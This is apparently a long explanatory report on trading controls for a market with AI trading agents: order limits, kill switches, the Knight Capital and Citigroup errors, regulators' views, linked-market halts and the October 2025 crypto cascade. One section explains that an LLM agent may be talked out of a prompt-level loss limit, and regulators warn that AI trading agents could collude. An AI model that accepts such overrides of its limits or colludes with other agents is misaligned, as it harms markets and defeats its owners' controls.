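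Giving cancellations priority is a good remedy for stale prices, but it can make a shortage of buyers worse. In the example with 400 sellers, suppose market makers placed the buy orders for 20,000 of the 45,000 shares and cancel them all when they notice the selling. If the exchange processes those cancellations first, buy orders for only 25,000 shares remain, and 15,000 of the shares for sale cannot be sold at any price.

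## What can firms, brokers and authorities switch off?

Halts and throttles affect everyone on a venue, including market makers, who are needed most in a crash. Controls closer to the trader can stop one faulty program without affecting the rest of the market. Trading firms and brokers apply most of these controls. They check each order before sending it and keep a kill switch for when the checks fail.

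### Five limits and what gets past them

Suppose a firm sets these limits for a program that trades a $100 share, usually a few hundred shares at a time.

| Limit on | Example | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | 5,000 shares | An order for 200,000 shares, typed by mistake | 40 orders for 5,000 shares each |
| Price | 3% from the last trade | An order to sell at $1 | Orders that follow the price down 1% at a time |
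| Position | 20,000 shares | A program that keeps buying | A program that buys and sells equal amounts at a loss |
| Loss | $50,000 a day | A program that loses money steadily | A large loss on a single trade |
| Rate | 20 orders a second | A runaway program | One enormous order |

Each limit has a gap that another one covers, so firms combine them.

A position limit also has to count orders that are still waiting. Suppose the program holds 15,000 shares and sends ten orders to buy 5,000 each before the first one trades. If the check counts only completed trades, all ten orders pass, and the program can end up with 65,000 shares. If the check also counts waiting orders, only the first one passes.

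All five limits apply to one trader at a time, so the 400 LLM agents in the earlier example would pass every check in the table.

### What the American and European rules require

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC introduced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access. The rule ended a practice in which some brokers lent customers their exchange identification and let the customers' orders skip the brokers' own checks.

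Under the market access rule, a broker must now reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The rule contains no figures, so each broker chooses its own limits. With narrow exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so customers cannot loosen them. Brokers test the controls periodically, and the chief executive certifies them every year, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. The rule does not mention kill switches.

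In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade with algorithms to be able to cancel any or all of their waiting orders immediately, on every venue. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset, though the firm doesn't need one button connected to all its systems. To cancel a subset, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

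RTS 6 also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. Firms must count every order toward these limits as soon as they send it. Another control switches off a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times, and the strategy stays off until a designated person turns it back on. Software that monitors trading must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

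The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, is a companion regulation that requires venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second. Venues must also have their own kill switch, which a member can ask them to use. They must be able to suspend a member on their own initiative or when a regulator asks, according to the text published by Better Regulation. In April 2025 ESMA proposed revised rules on circuit breakers and venues' resilience, as Markets Media's *ESMA delivers rules on single volume cap, SIs, circuit breakers* reports, but the 2017 regulation remains in force.

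### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 it began using new software to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm explains what went wrong.

Knight's router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. The new code reused a marker that had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left in the router's code. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

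Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, and it never retested Power Peg. As a result, when customers' orders with the reused marker reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. It unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. Knight first put its loss at $440 million, and the SEC's final figure was more than $460 million.

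From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Once trading had gone wrong, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

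The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router in roughly a second.

Knight checked customers' orders when they came in, but the router created the faulty orders afterwards. The SEC criticised the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A firm's final check has to come after any program that can create or change an order.

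### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to 2024 notices from two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares gradually over the rest of the day.

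The trader had seen a pop-up window with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the window without reading the rest. By the time the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The main Swedish share index briefly fell about 8 percent. The regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million and noted that it had no hard block (a limit nobody could override) to reject the whole basket.

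The program sold less than 1 percent of what it had received because it was working slowly. The trader needed minutes to notice the error, and a program that sold everything at once would have finished before then.

Warnings failed in both cases because they relied on someone to read them and act. A trader who sees hundreds of warnings, nearly all of them harmless, will learn to dismiss them. A hard limit avoids this problem but can reject a large order that the customer wants to place.

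A firm can reduce this problem by setting two thresholds. If a desk rarely sells more than $100 million at once, a $200 million basket could trigger a warning, and anything above $1 billion could require a second person's approval. Citigroup's basket was 444 times the higher threshold. Under RTS 6, a blocked order can similarly go ahead only in exceptional circumstances, after risk-management staff have checked it and a designated person has approved it.

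After the Citigroup crash, ESMA and national regulators examined how European firms check their orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such checks, but their practices often differed and were not always robust. The briefing is non-binding guidance.

### Why an LLM agent's limits must sit outside the model

An owner could write a loss limit into an LLM agent's prompt, such as an instruction to stop trading after losing $5,000. The limit would work only if the agent detected the loss, interpreted the instruction correctly and followed it. An agent that has just treated a fake press release as real may also accept a message that the limit no longer applies.

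It may also be too late. Suppose an agent decides every four minutes, as in the design Wang and Saxena measured, and has orders waiting to buy 2,000 shares at each of $99, $98, $97, $96 and $95. Just after it decides, bad news lowers the price to $90 within a minute.

| Where the $5,000 loss limit is | What happens | Shares bought | Loss at $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | All five orders trade before the agent next decides | 10,000 | $70,000 |
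| In a separate program that checks every trade | The program cancels the last three orders when the price reaches $97.25 | 4,000 | $34,000 |

The separate program only needs to add up gains and losses, so it can act within milliseconds. It should not wait for the agent to agree or explain itself. The agent should have no password that lets it raise the limit or open another account.

Even so, the loss is almost seven times the limit, because cancelling orders doesn't get rid of the 4,000 shares the agent has already bought. A position limit of 2,000 shares would have reduced the loss to $18,000. A program could also sell the shares as soon as the loss reached $5,000, but that would add to the selling.

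Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system. In *Monsters in the deep*, a speech on AI and financial stability, he argued that trading algorithms need both internal stop limits and external human oversight, including a kill switch (Hall, 2024). The automatic limits contain the damage in the first seconds, and a person then decides whether the algorithm should trade again.

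Most owners rent their model from another company, so they also need to be able to stop trading without that company's help. ESMA's briefing recommends that contracts for outsourced algorithms let the firm suspend them unconditionally, without the supplier's consent. It also advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after retraining it or replacing an outside supplier. The supplier of a rented LLM can update it without the firm doing either, so the firm needs to know when that happens.

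A private investor's agent usually trades through a broker, so the broker's automatic checks are a natural place to limit the agent from outside. The American market access rule already prevents customers from controlling these checks. But a broker sees only its own accounts, so an agent with accounts at three brokers could stay within each broker's limit while its total position was far too large.

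### The Bank of England's market-wide switch

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank has since become more concerned.

In *Agents of change*, a speech in June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown" (Breeden, 2026). She presented this as something to explore, partly through simulated markets, and did not say who would operate the guardrails. She also considered it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. Seers, reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift in approach after years of the Bank insisting that existing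 rules were enough.

In September the governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

In a 2024 speech, Hall explained how collusion could arise without anyone planning it. Programs that learn by trial and error in the same market can end up not competing hard, because they all earn more when none of them does. He cited simulations in which this reduced liquidity and made prices less informative. An order limit would not detect this collusion, because every order can be small and sensibly priced.

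The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single AI agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's assessment that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. This could cause harm even if every agent worked as its owner intended.

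That last point is a problem for a switch meant to turn off faulty models, because agents that correctly sell on true news can still use up every buy order.

The Bank considers the use of agents in the most important parts of finance limited so far. In a survey it published with the Financial Conduct Authority in October, 46 percent of the firms that answered the full survey used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. The figures cover many kinds of financial business, so they don't measure how much agents trade. The Bank and its AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology companies and universities, are also discussing how to govern agents.

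#### Who would pull it?

A regulator has the clearest authority to stop a whole market, but it would probably act too slowly. The steep part of the 2010 flash crash lasted about four and a half minutes. In a similar fall, officials would have that long to notice it, contact the exchanges, judge whether AI was responsible and agree to act. Hall pointed out in 2024 that a person would find it extremely difficult to tell whether a model's sudden change from buying to selling was an error or a response to real information.

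An exchange could act much faster, but only on its own venue. It also earns fees from trading, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

A company that supplies an LLM could cut off every agent that uses its model. This would stop those agents from making new decisions, but orders already waiting at the exchange would still trade. Customers who use the model for other purposes would also lose access. Agents using a model that anyone can download and run would carry on.

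An automatic rule could act fast enough, but one that stopped all trading when prices fell would be an ordinary market-wide circuit breaker. British share markets have no index-based halt like the American one, so such a rule would be new there, but it would not need to involve AI. A separate AI switch is useful only if it can stop AI orders while letting other trading continue.

#### Which orders come from AI?

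Blocking all algorithmic orders would stop nearly all professional trading, since ESMA's briefing describes professional trading without algorithms as the exception. A switch that stops only AI-driven orders would need those orders to be labelled, and several common arrangements are hard to label.

| How AI takes part | What the exchange receives | Would a label work? |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM agent decides and sends the order | An order from the agent's broker | Yes, if the owner or broker declares it |
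| An LLM proposes an order and a person approves it | An order from the person | Only if the rule covers approved proposals |
| An LLM writes a simple trading program, which then runs alone | An order from an ordinary program | Probably not, because no LLM makes the decision |
| An LLM agent decides to sell, and a broker's program splits the sale | Hundreds of small orders from the broker's program | Only if every small order carries the label |

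EU law already partly addresses the second arrangement. Under ESMA's interpretation, an order counts as algorithmic if software chose its price, timing or quantity, even when a person had to approve it. Software that only points out an investment opportunity does not make an order algorithmic, as long as the trade itself isn't automated.

Traders would also have a reason to leave the label off, because labelled orders would be blocked first. According to Business Quarter, financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it acted for and what authority it had. Firms can keep such records for later investigations, but a switch would need the same information attached to each order before it traded.

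#### What if it removes the market makers too?

Market makers use automated programs, and some may come to use the same AI models as other traders. Suppose sellers want to sell 30,000 shares, while buyers want 20,000 at close to the last price. AI-run market makers placed the buy orders for 15,000 of those 20,000 shares. If the switch cancels every order from AI, buy orders for only 5,000 shares remain.

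| Case | Shares for sale | Shares wanted | Excess for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Switch, when AI agents placed 24,000 of the sell orders | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch, when AI agents placed 12,000 of the sell orders | 18,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |

The switch helps only if it removes more selling than buying, and in an emergency perhaps nobody will know whether it will. The authority could exempt market makers, but then other firms would want to register as market makers to keep trading. An exempt market maker might also be running the model that caused the trouble.

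Stopping all trading for a few minutes avoids the immediate danger of selling into an empty order book, but 15,000 buy orders will still be missing from the reopening auction. Someone also has to decide when the AI agents may trade again. In 2010, firms' staff took longer to decide whether it was safe to resume than they had taken to stop, and a regulator reviewing hundreds of agents would have far more to check.

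### When every firm's switch trips at once

Firms can cause a similar shortage of buyers without a market-wide switch. Hall noted in 2024 that similar risk management and stop-loss rules can make traders act alike.

Suppose ten firms each bought 1,000 shares at $100, and each has a program that sells them all once the price falls far enough. Each firm's sale lowers the price by 30 cents, and no new buyers arrive. Bad news then takes the price to $98.

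| Falls at which the firms sell | Firms that sell | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| All at $2.00 | 10 | $95.00 |
| $2.00, $2.20, $2.40 and so on | 10 | $95.00 |
| $2.00, $2.50, $3.00 and so on | 1 | $97.70 |

Staggering the limits by 20 cents doesn't help, because each sale lowers the price by 30 cents and sets off the next firm's program. If the limits are 50 cents apart, the first sale doesn't trigger the second. The gap has to be larger than the price fall each firm causes, unless new buyers arrive between the sales.

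A kill switch that only cancels orders and blocks new ones adds no selling. But if the ten firms are market makers, their buy orders disappear together, and the next large sale pushes the price down much further, as it did in the first section's example.

A complete block can also leave a firm with a position it can't reduce. Suppose a firm buys shares and plans to sell index futures to protect itself against a fall in the market. If its switch trips before it sells the futures, the firm remains fully exposed to a fall.

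Reduce-only mode lets a trader place only orders that make its position smaller. A firm that holds 1,000 shares can sell up to 1,000 but can't buy more. A firm that has sold 1,000 shares short can buy up to 1,000. For a single firm with a faulty program, reduce-only mode is better than a complete block because it lets the firm close its position in an orderly way.

Reduce-only mode works less well when many firms use it at once. After a fall, market makers usually hold more shares than they want, because they have been buying from everyone else. If ten of them enter the mode together, they withdraw their buy orders but can still sell. If they had sold short before the fall, the same mode would let them buy, which would support the price.

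A rate limit makes reduce-only mode safer because it gives new buyers time to arrive. If each of the ten firms could sell only 100 shares a minute, their 10,000 shares would reach the market over ten minutes instead of at once. However, the firms would hold shares for longer while the price might be falling. ESMA's answer on kill switches allows for this kind of approach, since it mentions gradual procedures to limit the risk of a disorderly market.

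Large firms' loss limits probably differ already, because the firms have different amounts of capital and bought at different prices. Private investors' agents are more likely to have identical limits. A broker's app might, by default, stop every agent after a 5 percent loss in a day. Most owners would probably keep that setting, so thousands of agents with similar holdings could stop or sell at the same moment. The broker could instead give each account a different default between 3 and 8 percent. Owners would still have a limit, but the agents would no longer all start selling at the same price.

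Staggering the limits is harder to arrange between large firms, because those that sell first get the best prices. A regulator that assigned the limits would be choosing which firms lose most. It could instead collect the limits privately, work out how many firms would stop buying or start selling after a fall of 2, 3 or 5 percent, and ask some of them to change. Publishing the limits would be risky, because a trader who knew that ten firms would sell at $98 could sell shares short at $98.10, push the price down to trigger those sales, and buy the shares back at $95.

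## What happens when one market halts and linked markets keep trading?

A halt applies only on the venues whose rules require it. When one exchange stops trading in a share, a program that is still selling can send its orders to another exchange, or sell something whose price moves with the share.

### How selling moves between markets

A large American company's shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges. Brokers' routers typically send each order to the exchange displaying the best price. The SEC's trade-through rule supports this by preventing an exchange from trading at a worse price than another one displays. In June 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reports that proposed changes to Regulation NMS, which includes the rule, could come in early 2027. Without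 the rule, brokers would have more choice about where to send an order, but a seller still couldn't use a halted exchange.

Selling in index futures spreads to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. Suppose the shares in an index are worth 7,000 points and heavy selling takes the futures down to 6,930. A trader can buy the futures, sell the shares and keep most of the 70 points when the two prices meet again. This pushes share prices down, although nobody has learned anything new about the companies. A halt in the futures stops this arbitrage, but investors who wanted to sell futures may then sell shares instead.

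A market maker that buys shares of an exchange-traded fund from an investor normally sells the fund's underlying shares to protect itself. If those shares have halted, it can't protect itself this way and doesn't know what the fund is worth, so it offers a much lower price or stops trading.

### A halt that empties the next exchange

Suppose a share trades on a large exchange, A, and a small one, B, with these buy orders:

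| Buy price | Shares wanted on A | Shares wanted on B |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 3,000 | 500 |
| $99.90 | 3,000 | 500 |
| $99.50 | 4,000 | 500 |
| $98.00 | 5,000 | 500 |
| $90.00 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

While exchanges A and B are both open, a program can sell 3,000 shares at $100. If A halts and the program's router sends the whole order to B, the last 1,000 shares sell for $90 and the average price is $96.23. An order that would have sold entirely at $100 now pushes B's price down 10 percent, and any program that takes B's last trade as the share's price may start selling too.

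When market A halts and market B keeps trading, sell orders move to B faster than buy orders do. A router can redirect a market order to sell within milliseconds, but the buy orders for 20,000 shares on A stay there until their owners cancel them and enter new ones on B. Market makers' programs could do that quickly, but a halt gives them a reason to be cautious.

Similar routers make this worse because they all choose the same alternative. Ten programs selling 300 shares each can use up every buy order on B. If B had halted instead of A, the halt would have had almost no effect, since A holds 87 percent of the buy orders.

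### The stock market on 6 May 2010

During the flash crash, NYSE had a rule that slowed its trading in a share when the price moved quickly, typically by 2 to 4 percent. The exchange stopped automatic trading in the share and switched to a manual auction for a short time, to let more buyers arrive. NYSE called these trigger prices liquidity replenishment points. Other exchanges did not have to slow down, and other venues could bypass the prices NYSE displayed in the meantime. NYSE and Nasdaq together had only about half of all trading by then, down from 75 percent five years earlier, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

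The table's start times for slow mode come from CME Group, and its lowest prices come from the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

| Company | NYSE slow mode began | Lowest price | Time of lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 p.m. | $39.37 | 2:47:15 p.m. |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 p.m. | $0.01 | 2:47:54 p.m. |
| 3M | 2:50:36 p.m. | $67.98 | 2:46:06 p.m. |

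All three lows came after the futures market had paused and started to rise. Bids for Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Within one second, some people sold its shares for a cent and others paid more than $30.

The one-cent bids were stub quotes. Market makers had to offer both to buy and to sell, and some did so at prices so extreme that they never expected a trade. Once the real buy orders were gone, market orders to sell reached the stub quotes, and 7,416 trades took place at five cents or less. Market orders to buy also reached stub offers to sell, and shares of Sotheby's, the auction house, briefly traded at $99,999.9999.

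The SEC's chairman told Congress that, after the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40. Sellers whose trades were cancelled got their shares back, but an investor who had sold at 59 percent below that last price did not. Cancellation could hurt buyers who had already resold their shares. A firm that bought 1,000 Accenture shares at a cent each and resold them at $30 had its purchase cancelled but not its sale, so it had to buy 1,000 shares at about $40 to deliver them, at a loss of $10,000.

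### Did slow mode cause the one-cent trades?

CME argued that orders had moved from NYSE to venues that may have had less liquidity, and Euromoney wrote that slow mode had probably accelerated the fall. CME had an interest in this argument because the crash had begun in its futures. The preliminary report presented both sides, including the view that slow mode had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The regulators' final report that September did not support the claim that slow mode had worsened the crash.

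The timing fits CME's account for Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but not for 3M, whose lowest price came more than four minutes before slow mode began. Exchange-traded funds are a bigger problem for CME's account, because they made up about 70 percent of the securities with cancelled trades, and nearly all had their main listing on NYSE Arca, a separate exchange.

An exchange could use a "self-help" rule to stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly took more than a second to reply. The exchanges Nasdaq and BATS did this to Arca shortly before 2:40 p.m., which cut their customers off from the orders waiting there. CFTC and SEC staff considered this a possible reason why funds fell so far. They also considered market makers' difficulty in protecting themselves and investors' use of funds to leave the market quickly.

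Slow mode may have worsened the fall in some shares, but it cannot explain most of the collapses. Buyers were scarce everywhere, and any rule that separated some buyers from the rest made the remaining order books thinner. *Harmonized circuit breakers* (Subrahmanyam, 2012) reports a finding by Madhavan that fits this explanation, that shares whose trading was already spread over more exchanges fell disproportionately that day.

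### Evidence on coordinated halts

Subrahmanyam's review for the British government found little sign that halts calm linked markets. On 13 October 1989, circuit breakers took effect during a sharp fall in American shares and index futures. Kuhn, Kuserk and Locke found no evidence that they reduced volatility in either market the next day. Santoni and Liu found no significant effect on daily volatility up to 1991 from the coordinated rules that NYSE, CME and other exchanges had adopted after the 1987 crash.

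The second result is weaker than it seems because Santoni and Liu measured the effect of having a market-wide rule, not of using it; the rule first stopped share trading in 1997. Nobody has compared the same share on the same day with and without a halt on its other venues, and Subrahmanyam notes that even laboratory experiments had not yet tested whether trading moves to another market as a halt approaches.

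The argument for a common halt therefore relies mostly on logic. In the example above, a common halt would keep the 3,000 shares away from B and let the seller meet buyers from both exchanges in one auction. It would also prevent many extreme trades that exchanges would otherwise cancel afterwards, which Subrahmanyam considers a serious threat to investors' confidence.

When a halt covers all linked markets, a fund that can't sell its shares also can't limit its losses by selling index futures, as it normally could. Traders therefore have a stronger reason to sell before the halt. Reopening is also harder, because traders have no current price to refer to unless index futures reopen first, as they now do in America.

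Linking halts across exchanges also spreads mistaken halts. If ten exchanges each halt by mistake twice a year, and a halt on any one of them stops the rest, every exchange will halt needlessly 20 times a year. It would also make little sense to stop trading a share everywhere because one exchange's computers had failed.

Coordinated halts make the most sense when a share trades on several exchanges, because traders are buying and selling the same asset on all of them. Futures and funds serve purposes that shares don't, so it is often better to let them trade within price bands while the shares are halted.

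### Crypto exchanges on 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared trading halts. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell more than 14 percent from that day's high, and exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) and CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*.

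Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Suppose Ann puts up $1,000 as collateral and buys $10,000 of bitcoin futures. A fall of 10 percent would wipe out her collateral, as *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains, so the exchange tries to sell her position before then. Its program does this when the exchange's reference price falls to a set level. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger another customer's forced sale.

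If the price drops 15 percent before the exchange finds a buyer, Ann has lost $1,500, which is $500 more than she put up. Bob, who bet on a fall, is owed $1,500. Exchanges usually keep a reserve to cover such gaps. When it runs short, they use auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes profitable positions. The exchange might close Bob's position at the price where Ann's money ran out, so that he receives $1,000 and the exchange stays solvent. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that this has to be automatic because an exchange often can't recover a debt later where customers hold their own crypto.

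Bob may have been using the futures to protect $10,000 of bitcoin he owned on another exchange. If so, he has now lost that protection and may sell the bitcoin, so one exchange's rule for staying solvent could cause selling on another.

The worst of it took minutes. UTC is four hours ahead of New York time in October.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The cascade of forced sales begins |
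| 20:50 to 21:30 | Exchanges close $6.93 billion of positions |
| 21:15 | $3.21 billion of this happens in one minute |
| 21:16 to 21:21 | Hyperliquid, a large futures exchange, auto-deleverages many accounts |

The starting time is from *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), and the amounts are from CoinGecko. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates that Hyperliquid closed $2.047 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging in waves that day. An early wave mostly affected small tokens, and a later one affected bitcoin, ether and other large tokens. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* reports that Hyperliquid's open contracts had peaked at about $15.4 billion.

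*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* describes the chain as subcritical, which means that each forced sale triggered fewer than one more on average. Such a chain dies out, but it can still do a lot of damage. If each $1 of forced sales causes another 50 cents, an initial $1 grows to a total of 1/(1 − 0.5), or $2. At 90 cents, it grows to $10. The study also found that prices did not recover more slowly from small disturbances before the cascade, which is a common warning sign, so a trigger based on this sign would have missed it.

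#### One exchange's price

Some prices collapsed on only one exchange. The token ATOM briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while it traded at a dollar on most other venues, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*.

A local price like this can trigger forced sales that nothing else justifies. Suppose a trader must hold at least $8,000 in collateral and has posted 10,000 USDe. If the exchange values USDe at its local price of 65 cents, the collateral counts as $6,500 and the exchange closes the position. If it had used the median price across five exchanges, and the other four were trading normally at a dollar, the collateral would still have counted as $10,000. The law firm Seward & Kissel argues in *gone in 60 seconds* that the outcome might have been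 different if the price feed behind the forced sales had covered several exchanges.

However, if every exchange uses the same index, a real fall triggers forced sales on all of them at once. The exchanges could reduce this effect by using the shared price to check for errors but setting different levels at which they start to sell.

#### Could one exchange have halted alone?

An exchange that halts alone cannot sell its customers' losing positions while prices keep falling elsewhere. If a customer holds a $10,000 position with enough collateral to cover a 10 percent fall, and the price falls 12 percent on other exchanges during a 15-minute halt, the exchange reopens with a $200 loss on that account. Each exchange therefore has a reason to keep trading, even if all of them would be better off stopping together.

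The American stock market had closed at 20:00 UTC, 50 minutes before the cascade began, so traders could not turn to it. A market that has closed for the day affects linked markets much as a halted one does.

### Price limits for trading through the night

American shares now also trade for most of the night. Five exchanges launched overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to Lyudvig's *23/5 Trading Goes Live as Exchanges Compete for Overnight Liquidity* (2026). ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that the longer hours are mostly meant to serve overseas investors.

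In May, the exchanges and FINRA, as participants in the LULD Plan, proposed fixed overnight price bands of 20 percent to the SEC. They copied the bands from private venues that already traded at night. The SEC received no comments and approved the bands in August. Its *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* also sets a minimum width, which makes the bands much wider for low-priced shares. The order's examples assume that a share's 7:45 p.m. price equals its closing price.

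| Share price | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $80 | $120 |
| $10 | $7 | $13 |
| $2 | None, because $3 below the price is less than zero | $5 |

For a fund that doubles an index's daily moves, the band is twice as wide.

Clancy (2026) reports in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* that people at an SEC roundtable warned that price limits in round-the-clock trading could leave shares at unrealistic prices. Suppose a drug company's share closes at $100, and at 10 p.m. the company announces a failed trial that makes it worth $60. Nobody will pay $80, the lowest price the bands allow, so trading stops in practice until the bands end at 4 a.m. A fund with a tenth of its money in the company has lost 4 percent, but a program that values the share at $80 will calculate a loss of 2 percent and pay too much for the fund. If many programs use the same stale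 price, they will make this mistake at the same time.

If the price band is preventing a realistic price, the listing exchange can halt the share for the rest of the night. Investors then get no price, which is safer for programs that would otherwise rely on a wrong one. An automatic five-minute pause would do little, because trading would restart inside the same band. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), a poll by an American exchange, raised this doubt about combining halts with fixed bands. In the poll, 74 percent of members wanted price bands whenever exchanges are open. There are still none between 4 and 9:30 a.m., because the exchanges wanted prices to adjust freely to companies' morning announcements.

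At night, index futures halt for two minutes after a much smaller move than the 20 percent allowed for most shares. During the halt, programs selling the whole market can switch to index funds, whose order books are probably thin at that hour.

### What coordination requires

To halt together, venues need the same reference price. Otherwise, one will halt at a price at which another keeps trading. During the day, a single processor sends the Limit Up-Limit Down bands to every venue, as the SEC (2024) describes. For the night session, listing exchanges must send their bands to the processors by 8:55 p.m., five minutes before the bands take effect. Every venue then has the bands in advance and can block a trade outside them without waiting for a message.

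A halt that someone starts during trading does need a message, which takes time to arrive. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the minimum delays from a data centre in New Jersey are roughly:

| Destination | Distance | Minimum delay | Orders from a runaway program at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another New Jersey data centre | 50 km | 0.25 milliseconds | Fewer than 1 |
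| Chicago | 1,200 km | 6 milliseconds | 6 |
| London | 5,600 km | 28 milliseconds | 28 |
| Tokyo | 11,000 km | 55 milliseconds | 55 |

If each venue halts as soon as it receives the message, trading stops in New Jersey almost 6 milliseconds before it stops in Chicago, and fast traders can use the gap to sell futures. The message could instead set a time for every venue to halt, such as 60 milliseconds later. That requires synchronised clocks, because a venue whose clock is 20 milliseconds slow will keep trading for 20 milliseconds longer. The venues must also keep the message from traders until the halt begins, because a fast firm that learned of it early would have plenty of time to sell first.

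These delays hardly matter for slow agents that act alike. The 400 LLM agents in the earlier example sell 500 shares a second, so they sell only 30 in 60 milliseconds. It matters more that the halt covers every venue they can reach.

Someone also needs the authority to start a common halt. For a single American stock, the main listing exchange has that authority. For the whole American market, the exchanges have agreed in advance on an automatic rule, so the SEC and the CFTC don't have to discuss whether to halt trading. Crypto exchanges in different countries have no equivalent body, so any common halt would need an agreement between competitors. According to CoinGecko, OKX's chief executive publicly blamed the marketing of its competitor Binance for the scale of the October crash.

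An agreement between venues on trading halts has to cover lost connections. A venue that loses contact with the others could keep trading and miss a halt, or it could stop, which would mean a damaged cable could interrupt the market. A reasonable compromise is to let the venue trade only within the last price band it received, and to stop trading there if contact doesn't return within a few seconds.

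## Which controls hold up against simulated traders that act alike?

Researchers can use an agent-based simulation to test how a different halt rule might have changed an event like the flash crash of 2010, which can't be rerun in the real market. In such a simulation, many simulated traders each follow their own trading rule, and their orders determine the price.

At each small step of the simulation, some traders check the price and any news and send orders. An order book or a formula turns those orders into a new price, and the traders respond to it in the next step. Researchers can run the same market with and without a halt, using the same random numbers, so any difference must come from the halt.

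A simulation like this cannot forecast what a real market will do. Mizuta and Yagi argue in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* that its purpose is to find possible mechanisms, and that the model should be simple because a complicated one can produce almost any result. They checked that their model reproduced two features of nearly all real markets: extreme price changes are more common than they would be under a bell curve, and large changes tend to follow other large changes. This is a weak test, because an earlier model of fast and slow traders passed a similar one with and without the fast traders, even though crashes happened only when the fast traders were present.

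### Fast traders that sell together by chance

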